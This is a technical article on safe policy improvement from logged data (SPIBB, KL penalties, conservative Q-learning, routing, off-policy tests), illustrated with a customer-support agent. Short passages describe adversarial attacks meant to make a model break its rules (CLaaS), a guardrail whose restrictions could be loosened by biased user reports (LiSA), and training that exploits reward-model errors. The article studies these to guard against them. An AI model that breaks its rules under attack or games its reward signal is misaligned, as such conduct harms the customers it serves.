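The first test was a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to travel between opposite corners. A move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5%, and to each side 10%. The baseline's performance was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a log, computed a policy from it with each method and measured the policy's true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times for logs of 10 to 10,000 runs. They reported the average over all repetitions and the average over the worst 1%, which shows how poorly a method can do with an unlucky log.

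Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies. This could happen even with large logs, because some actions remained rare in them. Over the worst 1% of repetitions, SPIBB stayed near or above the baseline, except for slight losses when the threshold was low and the log held only ten runs. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was more cautious but still came close to the best possible performance on large logs.

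The second test used a new random problem for each repetition. These problems had four actions and 50 situations according to the main text, but an appendix lists 25 situations. Laroche and colleagues also varied the quality of the baseline, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way from random choice to the best policy. When the baseline was very good, an update could improve on it only slightly but could do much worse, and only the SPIBB methods remained safe over the worst 1% of runs.

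The third test was the simulated helicopter, where SPIBB used pseudo-counts and a neural network, which the theorem does not cover. The logs held 10,000 to 30,000 steps, and each setting had 300 training runs. Ordinary deep learning produced policies that did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs scored as badly as the task allowed. SPIBB beat the baseline on average even with a threshold of 1, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did so over the worst 10% of runs. SPIBB still improved on the baseline when the helicopter's movements were noisier. With less noise the baseline did better, which left less room for improvement.

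These are good results for a simple rule, but the researchers could try many thresholds and see which were safe by running every policy in the simulator. A developer with one log can't do that, and a threshold that was safe in a grid world may not be safe with customers.

### When the baseline is poor

Copying the baseline protects the agent only if the baseline performs well. In the random problems, when the baseline was barely better than random choice, ordinary learning and a method that subtracts a penalty for thin data tied for best, both on average and over the worst runs. SPIBB stayed too close to the weak baseline when logs were small, and caught up only as the logs grew.

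The support agent could lose in the same way. If 90% of escalated cases really stayed closed, escalating every complaint would raise the average by about 0.27. SPIBB would still keep escalation at 1% until the log held 100 escalations, which would take roughly 9,000 more complaints. The baseline's low escalation rate contributes as much to this loss as the update rule does.

SPIBB can also preserve a fault. Suppose the baseline closes 5% of complaints in some rare language without answering them. The log would contain only a handful of these cases, so the updated agent would keep closing 5% of such complaints unanswered. When developers know that an action is wrong, they should remove it by hand.

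### Never raising a thinly logged action

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of an action with little data but never raise it. Suppose only three of the support agent's ten escalated complaints had stayed closed. The original rule would still escalate 1% of complaints. The variant would stop escalating and give a credit every time.

In most experiments the variant performed better than the original rule and was safer, probably because a reasonable baseline takes good actions more often than bad ones, so its rare actions tend to be poor. When the logs came from a random policy, rare actions no longer tended to be poor, and the original rule did slightly better.

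The theorem doesn't cover the variant, because the variant acts on estimates from very few cases whenever it removes an action. The possible loss on a single decision is small, since it can't exceed the share removed. In the support example, the loss would be at most 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 even if every escalation succeeded. But a removed action no longer appears in later logs, so a developer who updates repeatedly could never discover that the removal was a mistake. Laroche and colleagues note that the variant's advantage may not hold under repeated updating.

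### Soft limits and the flaw in their proof

A threshold treats 99 cases as too few and 100 as plenty. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a gradual limit. In every situation, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(x, a) · |π_new(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions a

Here e(x, a) is the error bound for the pair, which is proportional to 1/√N(x, a), and ε is the total allowance for change. The update can now slightly change how often the agent takes a rarely logged action, but this uses far more of the allowance than the same change to a well-logged one.

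For the support agent with δ = 0.05, the error bounds are 0.118 for explanations, 0.179 for credits and 0.979 for escalations. Moving one percentage point of complaints from explanations to credits uses about 0.003 of the allowance, while moving it to escalations uses about 0.011. Credits give a larger gain per unit of allowance, so the update moves complaints to them first. With an allowance of ε = 0.02, the agent could move 6.7 percentage points from explanations to credits, giving 62% explanations, 37% credits and 1% escalations. The true average would rise by only 0.0067. Replacing every explanation with a credit would take an allowance of about 0.205.

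Nadjahi and colleagues gave two proofs of safety. The first requires that, in every situation, the new policy's actions have an average estimated value under the baseline at least as high as that of the baseline's actions. The loss is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ). The algorithms meet this condition if they improve the policy only once. The full versions improve it many times and rely on the second proof, which assumes that the expected estimation error at the next step is at most κ times the current error, for some constant κ below 1/γ.

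Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Their counterexample is a single action that leads to n situations with equal probability. If the log contains N cases of the action, each next situation has about N/n cases. Since errors shrink with the square root of the count, the error in each next situation is about √n times as large. An uneven split increases the average error.

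Suppose the support agent looks up 200 accounts, and 100 show a duplicate charge while 100 do not. The error in each of the two next situations is √2, or 1.41, times the error for the lookup. With a discount of 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.053. Two outcomes are enough to break the assumption for any discount above about 0.71, and multi-step agents usually need a higher one. Scholl and colleagues also searched the original study's random problems and, for discounts above 0.6, found no baseline and log for which the assumption held at every pair.

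The criticism is therefore correct. It affects every claim that the full soft algorithms are provably safe, including one that Simão and colleagues repeated, but not the theorem for the original copying rule.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the soft method by enforcing the condition from the other proof at every step. That proof had applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true mean, to values computed from the estimated model. They replaced those values with averages of logged returns. The repaired version still requires the returns to be independent, which is a strong assumption in long sequences because returns measured a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

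For a one-step complaint, the condition is easy to meet and the repaired guarantee is useful. With only 1,000 cases, the update that moves 6.7 percentage points to credits is guaranteed to lose no more than 0.02 with probability at least 95%. However, the developer forgoes about nine tenths of the available gain.

### How much data a useful guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues compared these methods in 10,000 repetitions each, on the random problems and on a simulated river, where a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. Methods that penalise thin data did better on average, but methods that restrict changes to the policy did better over the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs. The best restricting method was a soft version of the never-raise rule, which has no proof of safety. The repaired soft method did almost as well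 as the original, whose proof was flawed.

The researchers had chosen the settings for these comparisons by performance alone. For the soft methods, the best setting was δ = 1, which means accepting a 100% probability of failure. They therefore ran the river task again with settings that gave a meaningful guarantee, allowing a loss of 8 from a baseline performance of 29.5.

The original SPIBB rule could not be included in the comparison because it requires too many cases per pair. Scholl and colleagues give the threshold as 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05, but that number matches δ = 0.95. For 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million, which makes the rule even harder to apply. The table shows the true performance of the other methods over the worst 1% of runs. DUIPI is an older method that lowers each action's estimated value according to its estimated variance.

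| Logged steps | Repaired soft method, error from counts | Repaired soft method, error from counts and variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The best possible performance was 43.1. The soft method's guaranteed minimum was 21.5 at every log size, only slightly above the 20.7 that random choice achieved. Its policies stayed well above that minimum in the tests, so the bound was very loose. DUIPI's bound was much tighter, but it relies on approximations and on the values being normally distributed. The task had 125 pairs, so a million steps amount to about 8,000 cases per pair, more than most developers could collect for every situation a conversational agent meets.

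### Tighter bounds

Much of the original threshold comes from the term 2^|X|, which appears because an action might lead to any of the |X| situations and the proof has to control the error for every possible set of them. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two possible outcomes. For an action that can lead to three situations, the first step leads to either the first situation or "one of the others". If it is one of the others, a second step determines which. Every policy performs the same in the rewritten problem, which is used only in the proof, so the update algorithm doesn't change.

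The logarithm in the bound then becomes ln(8|X|²|A|²/δ). For the case with 25 situations, the threshold drops from about 33 million to about 18 million. Wienhöft and colleagues also derived a sharper bound from the exact distribution of an unknown yes-or-no probability, which lowers the threshold to about 13 million. The advantage grows with the number of situations, because the original threshold rises in proportion to that number and the new ones only with its logarithm. The two-answer bound does not help in small problems with many actions. For the support agent's single situation, the original formula gives the smaller threshold.

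Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds still require an infeasible amount of data. With 100 situations, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the best one requires more than 10 million cases per pair. For their experiments, they therefore picked a small threshold, computed the margin it implied, and found the lower threshold that gave the same margin under the new bounds. In the grid world, this let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data. But the margins they matched were far too wide to give a meaningful guarantee, as with the thresholds of 10 and 20. The experiments show that a less cautious setting worked on these tasks, but they provide no evidence that the new bounds make small logs safe.

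Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data requirement further. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts of pairs that follow the same probabilities. If a billing database times out equally often whatever the customer is complaining about, every lookup in the log helps estimate the same probability. They also remove actions that could not be part of a best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. Across five test environments, they report needing several orders of magnitude less data for the same guarantee. But the developer has to know in advance which probabilities are equal. If customers who write in a second language react differently to credits, pooling them with everyone else hides the difference and invalidates the guarantee.

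### Penalties and worst-case planning

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can lower the estimated reward of thinly logged actions. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that replaces the average reward R̂(x, a) with

R̂(x, a) − κ/√N(x, a)

and then optimises as usual. For the support agent, κ = 1 lowers escalation from 0.90 to 0.58, credits from 0.70 to 0.64 and explanations from 0.60 to 0.56, so credits win. Any κ between about 0.8 and 5 gives the same result. Below that range the agent always escalates, and above it the agent always explains. Unlike SPIBB, the penalty method leaves no escalations at all, and the next log would therefore contain no new evidence about them.

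The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the penalty constant κ. In the grid world the theoretical value was about 100, but only 0.003 worked well. At 0.002 the penalty had no effect, and at 0.004 the method avoided the goal because the log had few cases near it. Scholl and colleagues' best values were 0.05 for the random problems and 2 for the river. Because reward scales differ between tasks, a developer cannot simply reuse κ from one task in another. Even with the best κ in the grid world, some runs with small logs were catastrophic, which the high average concealed.

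Robust optimisation chooses the policy that performs best in the least favourable plausible environment. In the grid world, it did worse than ordinary learning. The log had the most data about the centre of the grid, so the method kept the agent there instead of sending it to the goal. It failed because it favours policies whose own performance is predictable, while SPIBB only has to control the difference from the baseline. A developer could instead look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the baseline, but finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general.

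### The support agent's first update

The candidate for the support agent is the policy that SPIBB computed with a threshold of 100, which gives a credit in 99% of cases and escalates the other 1%. The general theorem offers no useful assurance for this policy, but an ordinary calculation does, putting the typical error of the estimated 0.069 gain at about 0.022. This calculation works because the problem has a single step and the new policy shifts complaints between two well-logged actions.

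The result also depends on treating all disputed charges as one situation. If the developer divided them into the 60 situations counted earlier, no action in a typical situation would have close to 100 cases, and SPIBB would leave the baseline unchanged.

The new policy never explains a charge, so the next log would contain no evidence about explanations. If the developer kept explaining the charge in a random 5% of cases, the average would fall by about 0.005, but the log would still include about 50 explanations per 1,000 complaints.

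## Applying the rule to language-model agents

The support agent's first update changes only how often the agent explains, credits or escalates. The agent's software can pick the decision using the new probabilities and let the unchanged model write the reply, so the finite-case calculation still applies. But a developer may want to change the text too, for example by retraining the model to explain charges more clearly. Almost none of the new replies would already be in the log, so a minimum count would block every change.

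One option is to learn coarser actions from the data. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) describes PolicyLift, which learns a small set of codes for logged outputs, chosen so that the logs contain comparable cases under different codes. It then learns which code to use in each situation, and the existing system still produces the text. The developer can count cases per code, as with the support agent's three decisions, though two replies with the same code may still affect customers differently. Other methods work on the text directly and replace the count with something else.

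### Penalising distance from the deployed model

The developer can subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the baseline. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, a) ] − α · KL(π ‖ π_b), where KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σ π(a|x) · ln( π(a|x) / π_b(a|x) )

averaged over the logged situations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy favours actions that the baseline rarely took. The constant α sets the price of change.

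The penalty suits language models because both the old and new versions can compute the probability of any text. The developer samples replies from the new version and averages the difference between the two log-probabilities. No customer has seen these replies, so a second model, fitted to the logs, has to estimate their rewards. The penalty limits how far training can exploit that model's errors.

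With a short list of actions, the best policy has an exact form: each baseline probability times exp(r̂/α), rescaled to sum to 1, where r̂ is the action's logged success rate. For the support agent this gives:

| α | Explain | Credit | Escalate | Divergence | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 0.0015 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 40.4% | 47.8% | 11.8% | 0.30 | 0.642 |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 31.9% | 58.1% | 2.19 | 0.603 |

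At α = 0.05 the agent does worse than the baseline's 0.6295, because it relies on the ten lucky escalations. The penalty uses the baseline's probability of taking an action in place of the action's count in the log, which is a poor substitute. An action that the baseline takes 1% of the time gets the same penalty whether the log holds ten cases of it or ten thousand. If the baseline chose at random, every action would have plenty of data, yet the penalty would still push the new policy towards random choice.

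A weak guarantee remains for single decisions. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with average divergence D can lose at most √(D/2) on a reward between 0 and 1, however wrong the reward estimates are. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.02 with this bound requires a divergence of at most 0.0008. The support agent could then move about 1.8 percentage points of complaints from explanations to credits, for a gain of about 0.002. In a sequence of decisions, changing the policy also changes which situations the agent reaches. The general bound on that shift grows with the square of the planning horizon, a factor of 400 at a discount of 0.95.

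### What an average divergence hides

Suppose customers report a stolen phone in 1% of the support agent's cases. The current version escalates 99% of these cases and explains the charge in the rest. A new version explains the charge in all of them and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence from the current version is ln(100), or about 4.6, in the stolen-phone cases and zero elsewhere, so the average is about 0.046.

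That is about the same as a mild change made everywhere. Moving the disputed-charge policy from 69% explanations and 30% credits to 55% explanations and 44% credits gives a divergence of 0.044. The average reward also hides harm confined to rare cases. Here, the success rate over all cases could fall by at most 0.0099.

Averaging over tokens further lowers the measured divergence. If a 200-token reply differs only at one point, where the new model always writes a word that the old one chose 1% of the time, the divergence per token is 0.023, even if that word is "not" and could reverse the reply's meaning.

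A developer can look at the largest divergences, or cap the divergence in every situation, as the soft limit on policy changes does. A check on 1,000 random cases would include about ten stolen-phone cases, each with a divergence of 4.6. It would usually miss something as rare as the one-in-10,000 leak of bank details, so the developer has to add rare, serious cases by hand.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The penalty is large for new behaviour and small for dropping rare behaviour, so removing all the support agent's escalations adds only 0.01 to it.

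### Pushing down the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning leaves the policy free and changes the value estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training objective, so that the learner minimises

λ · ( E[Q(x, a)] for a from π − E[Q(x, a)] for a from π_b ) + ½ · E[ (Q(x, a) − target)² ]

The target is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The λ term lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions the baseline took. With only one decision, the result is Q(x, a) = r̂ − λ(π(a|x)/π_b(a|x) − 1).

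For the support agent, a policy of always escalating has an estimated value of 0.90 − 99λ, and always giving a credit has 0.70 − 2.33λ. With λ = 0.01 these are −0.09 and 0.677, against 0.633 for the baseline, so always giving a credit has the highest estimate. Always escalating would look best if λ were below about 0.002, and the developer would keep the baseline if λ were above about 0.029. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the total reduction equals another measure of distance between the two policies, the Pearson χ² divergence, when the learner can represent the values exactly.

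The choice of λ still depends on counts. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, and the λ required shrinks as the log grows. Such a lower bound would justify an update if it exceeded the baseline's known performance. But the basic proof assumes that the baseline took every action at least sometimes in each logged situation, which is unrealistic for free text. The extension to neural networks relies on an idealised model of how they learn.

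In tests on simulated control tasks and games, the method often reached two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that performance on logs mixing expert and random behaviour fell as the random share grew. A baseline that often acts badly is therefore a poor reference for this method too.

### Learning only from logged successes

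A more cautious developer can train the model to imitate logged actions that went well, without estimating the value of any others. Training maximises the log-probability of each logged reply, weighted by exp(reward/α) or simply by 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The number of examples of each action serves as its count, so ten lucky escalations have little influence because they contribute only nine of the 633 examples.

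The drawback is that the gain is small. If the support agent imitated its 633 closed cases, it would choose almost as before, and its true average would rise by only 0.003, to 0.632, compared with a gain of 0.069 from SPIBB. Smaller values of α do not help, because with rewards of 0 or 1 the weighting cannot favour successes more than the plain filter does. Larger gains require estimating how well each action does on average. Implicit Q-learning does this from logged actions alone, by fitting the upper part of the range of logged returns.

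None of this guarantees improvement, since a model that imitates good replies imperfectly can still make new mistakes. Training against bad examples is riskier, because lowering the probability of a bad reply makes other replies more likely, and the log doesn't show which ones. For example, *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) describes training code models on a fixed public set of programs with recorded execution results, using an objective that raises the probability of programs that beat their group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

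### Routing between the old and new policies

A developer can also keep both versions and let the new one act only where the logs support it:

π_route(a|x) = π_new(a|x) if N(x) ≥ N_min, and π_b(a|x) otherwise

Here N(x) is the number of logged cases like x. Suppose 950 of the support agent's 1,000 complaints are in English and 50 are in a second language, and about 15 of those 50 received credits. With a threshold of 100, the new policy handles the English complaints and the old policy handles the rest. If credits work equally well in both languages, the gain falls from 0.069 to about 0.066. If credits confuse customers who write in the second language, those customers are no worse off than before.

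For single decisions, customers who stay with the old policy have that protection with certainty, as long as the router sorts cases correctly. Customers who get the new policy have the SPIBB guarantee only if that policy also sticks to well-logged actions. With text, the count again depends on what the developer treats as similar, so if the similarity measure is faulty, the router sends unsupported cases to the new model.

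Longer conversations complicate switching between models. If the new model handles three turns and the router then returns the customer to the old model, the old model has to continue from a transcript it would not have produced. Routing whole conversations avoids this, but then the developer has to choose the model based on the first message.

*SeqRoute* (2026) shows that a router can learn from production logs. The method uses conservative offline learning to choose a model for each request in a session, and relabels old logs with hypothetical budgets. The router is designed to stay within a cost budget, so the paper doesn't test whether routing protects customers from a worse new model.

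### Offline learning for dialogue since 2019

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried the divergence penalty on conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months, then computed rewards from the conversations, including the user's sentiment, the length of the chat and the number of words typed. Each action was the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

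Jaques and colleagues penalized their learner for KL divergence from a pretrained language model. The learner also estimated each value several times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest estimate. They report that this significantly outperformed earlier offline methods when people chatted live with the trained models. The pretrained model had learned from existing interaction data, and people then chatted with it to produce logs. The penalty therefore kept the new policy near a version that people had already used, much as a penalty for leaving the baseline would. But the logs also included chats with many other models, which had different designs and training data.

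Offline learning has since moved in two directions. One is to control choices around a language model, as SeqRoute does. *HarnessMDP* (2026) learns a controller for the harness while the model stays frozen, and acknowledges that its results depend on the quality, diversity and coverage of the logs. The other is to train the model's text generation. Newer methods for this start from a capable pretrained model and adjust its probabilities directly, without a value for every possible next word. Their main safeguard is often a clip, which removes the incentive to change a reply's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls conservatism the dominant design principle of offline learning.

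### Learning from agent logs without new interaction

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, train an agent from recorded multi-step tasks without running the tasks again. The name stands for step-advantage policy distillation. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, on the judgements of another, the teacher. The method works as follows:

1. Cut each recorded task into decision points, each with the history up to that point.
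2. Have the student write eight responses at each point, without carrying any of them out.
3. Score each response by how much more probable its action is under the teacher than under the student.
4. Subtract the average score of the eight, and train the student towards responses that score above it.

Two smaller terms supervise individual tokens and penalise malformed or repeated actions. Subtracting the average removes any error that affects all eight scores equally, such as when a strange transcript leads the teacher to overrate every reply by the same amount. It does not remove errors that favour some replies over others, so if the teacher wrongly prefers credits, the student learns to prefer them too.

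The student had 1.5 billion parameters and the teacher 3 billion. The tests covered household tasks in a text game, a simulated online shop and questions that required searching. With a teacher that had learned by imitating recordings, the student succeeded in 96.6% of household tasks and 59.4% of shopping tasks. Without the step comparison, the rates were 94.0% and 53.1%. These gaps only suggest that the comparison helps, because a success rate near 60% measured on a round of 128 tasks has a typical error of about 4 points.

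The evidence on forgetting is much stronger. Diao and colleagues trained one student model on shopping, then household tasks, then search, and compared it with a student model that imitated the recordings.

| Training completed | New method: shopping | New method: household | Imitation: shopping | Imitation: household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.3% | 16.4% | 51.6% | 15.3% |
| Then household tasks | 57.0% | 96.1% | 22.7% | 92.2% |
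| Then search | 50.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 7.8% |

This matters for a deployed agent because an update meant to fix one kind of complaint should not change how the agent handles others. Each training step was also 4.7 to 12.4 times faster than a step of distillation that ran the tasks live.

The choice of teacher had a large effect. On shopping tasks, a teacher trained by live trial and error scored 64.8%, compared with 59.7% for one trained by imitation, but its student scored only 53.4%, compared with 59.4% for the other teacher's student. Diao and colleagues attribute the student's lower score to recorded histories that didn't resemble its teacher's own. On household tasks, the trial-and-error teacher's student scored 69.3%, while a student that only imitated the recordings scored 90.6%.

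The method doesn't count logged evidence, and a high score means only that the teacher would be more likely to act that way. Diao and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't guarantee better task performance and that the method doesn't add situations missing from the recordings. The recordings in the two simulated environments were also expert demonstrations, which are cleaner than a support agent's own logs. An agent's logs would also include outcomes, which the method doesn't use.

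### Updating behind a chat interface

*CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and updates the model while it serves users. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface and stores each conversation with a reward in a buffer. It trains on random batches from the buffer and loads the new weights into the running model. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

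The test used 100 scenarios in which an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow a list of rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had three attempts per scenario and learned from earlier ones. A program checked the rules and supplied the reward. The model resisted 27.2% of the time without updates and 24.1% when records of past attacks were added to its prompt. The best training method, self-distillation, raised the rate to 75.2%, averaged over nine runs. In self-distillation, a slowly updated copy of the model receives the checker's feedback, and the model learns to match the copy's responses. Success on scenarios not yet used for training averaged 61.2%, so the model didn't just memorise attacks.

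How long a conversation stays in the buffer turned out to be critical:

| Updates for which a conversation stays | REINFORCE++ | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | Collapsed | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ is a simpler method that raises the probability of well-rewarded responses. In this table, its best setting was one step away from the setting where it collapsed. Old conversations come from an older policy, and the correction for the difference between that policy and the current one eventually fails. In a live system, customers would get responses from the collapsed version.

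Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and tested one model on one task, with settings they had tuned by hand for that task. A checking program gives an immediate and reliable verdict, which billing customers don't. They measured only resistance to attacks, so their results don't show whether the model became less helpful to ordinary users. The clipped update is measured against the version that produced the conversation. That version changes with every update, so small steps can add up to a large departure from the version the developer last approved. The system doesn't count evidence, hold back thinly supported changes or test before release, so the developer would have to add those steps.

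### Changes to prompts, skills and memory

The effects of a harness edit are hard to bound. Weight training can proceed in small steps, but a sentence is either in the prompt or not. An instruction to credit small disputed charges might also lead the support agent to credit late fees, or to promise refunds when a customer only asks how they work. A skill, a stored procedure the agent can call, affects every situation in which the agent decides to use it.

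Before any customer sees an edit, the developer can estimate what share of decisions it will change by running the old and new harnesses on the same logged situations and comparing their decisions. If none of 300 random cases changes, fewer than about 1% of similar cases will, with 95% confidence. This test covers only the next decision in each conversation, and it doesn't measure whether a changed decision is better, which the release gate has to establish.

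*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), short for lifelong safety adaptation, limits an edit's reach by requiring evidence before the edit takes effect. It applies this method to a guardrail, a model that decides whether an agent's proposed action is allowed. The base guardrail never changes. Users report its mistakes, and at the end of each day a stronger model turns the reports into at most three general rules, such as one that lets professionals in confidential roles share public information. For each new case, the system retrieves rules on similar subjects and adds them to the guardrail's prompt.

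Each general rule has a number of supporting reports s and contradicting reports c. Starting from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the system computes the accuracy that the rule exceeds with 95% probability. It uses the rule only if this figure is at least 0.55:

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Lower estimate of accuracy | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
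| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |

A rule that succeeded in its only case would score 100% on plain accuracy, just as the ten escalations scored 90%, but the lower estimate keeps the rule from qualifying. If no rule qualifies, the base guardrail decides alone, so LiSA is also a form of routing. Where similar cases have had opposite verdicts, LiSA also writes narrow rules for each verdict and shows them with their counts, without applying the threshold.

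Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful actions. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The unchanged guardrail scored 0.818, a memory of general rules without the threshold or narrow rules scored 0.936, and LiSA scored 0.962. When the simulation flipped 20% of the reported verdicts at random, the general-rules memory fell to 0.857, LiSA to 0.917, and LiSA without its threshold to 0.854, so the threshold helps mainly when the reports are unreliable. With accurate reports, most of LiSA's advantage came from the narrow rules.

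The guarantee for a single rule is weak. At the default setting, the bound on a qualifying rule's expected error is (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. The estimate after five clean reports is lower, about 14%, but both figures assume that each report is an independent test of the rule. The system's first counts break that assumption because it treats all of a day's reports as one group and credits each new rule with every report whose verdict matches the rule's. If users report five unrelated actions that the guardrail wrongly blocked, a rule about any one of them starts with five supports and qualifies immediately.

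The reports are also a skewed sample because they include only mistakes, and in the simulation every mistake led to a report. Random errors in the verdicts are easier to handle than bias from a group of users who all want the same restriction lifted. Kim and colleagues say their results support each component separately but don't guarantee how the whole system will behave.

A developer using this approach for the support agent should count only reports relevant to the rule, and require stronger evidence for rules that permit actions than for rules that forbid them. LiSA allows separate thresholds, though Kim and colleagues did not show that these thresholds control the balance of errors. If the lower estimate must reach 0.95 before a rule may permit the release of account details, the rule would need 58 supporting reports and no contradicting ones. Until then, the base guardrail would decide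 those cases.

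## Testing a candidate before it is released

The support agent's candidate policy gives a credit in 99% of disputed-charge complaints and escalates the other 1%. The developer expects it to beat the baseline by 0.069, but that figure comes from the same 1,000 cases used to choose the policy, so it may be too high, as the escalation estimate was. The developer therefore needs a second estimate, from cases not used to choose the policy, and a limit on that estimate's likely error.

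Off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate's performance from logs that the baseline produced. Letting the candidate handle real complaints would also provide an estimate, but it would expose customers to an untested policy.

### Reweighting the old cases

The basic method is importance weighting. Each logged case gets a weight, which is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the baseline's. The estimate is the average of weight times reward:

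ρ̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ|xᵢ)

The baseline gave credits in 30% of complaints and the candidate would give them in 99%, so each credited case has to stand for 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 cases. Suppose the developer leaves the baseline running for another 1,000 complaints and, to keep the numbers simple, gets the same counts as before:

| Action | Logged cases | Stayed closed | Weight | Weighted successes |
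|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the charge | 690 | 414 | 0 | 0 |
| Give a credit | 300 | 210 | 3.3 | 693 |
| Escalate | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 633 | | 702 |

The candidate's estimated success rate is 0.702, against 0.633 for the baseline. On average over many possible logs, the candidate's estimate equals its true success rate, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct and the baseline has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If the candidate offered payment plans, which the baseline never offered, the weighted average would leave out their successes and be too low.

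To find out how reliable the gain of 0.069 is, the developer can compute it case by case as (wᵢ − 1)rᵢ. A closed credit case counts 2.3, a closed explanation counts −1, and every other case counts 0. The average is 0.069, and its standard error, the typical error of such an average, is 0.039. If averages like this one follow a normal distribution, the developer can be 95% confident that the true gain is at least

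0.069 − 1.645 × 0.039 = 0.005

The candidate passes, but barely. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without the normal assumption, using only the fact that every value lies between −1 and 2.3, a range of 3.3:

0.069 − 3.3 · √( ln(20) / 2n )

With 1,000 cases, the lower bound on the average gain is −0.059, so the candidate fails. If the average gain stayed at 0.069, the bound would rise above zero only after about 3,430 cases. A developer willing to accept the loss of 0.02 used earlier would need about 2,060 cases.

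### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of bound into a complete update procedure. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and a probability δ, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the logged runs in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to find a single candidate, the one with the best predicted performance among those that seem likely to pass the test.
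3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The probability of returning a policy below the required performance is then at most δ. The developer can produce the candidate by any method, including a copying rule, a prompt edit or a guess, because the guarantee comes entirely from the test. This is the main difference from baseline bootstrapping, whose guarantee depends on how the algorithm builds the policy.

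The test set must be used for only one candidate, because testing two can raise the chance of a wrong acceptance to 2δ. If a developer tested 20 useless prompt edits at δ = 0.05 and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The developer can instead compare all 20 on the search set and test only the best. Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk, which can reach kδ over k updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) makes this clear in correcting the original paper's figure of 2δ.

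With little data, the search can settle on a policy that scores very well on the search set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues limit this by searching only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. For example, if the new policy's share is one half and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the share by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on some of the search data and checking on the rest.

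### Three ways to compute the bound

Thomas and colleagues tried three bounds. The strictest is a concentration inequality, related to Hoeffding's, that they had developed in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It lowers every weighted return above some cap to the cap, so that a few huge weights cannot dominate. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Capping the weighted returns can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the uncapped one. The second bound uses a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third uses the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages.

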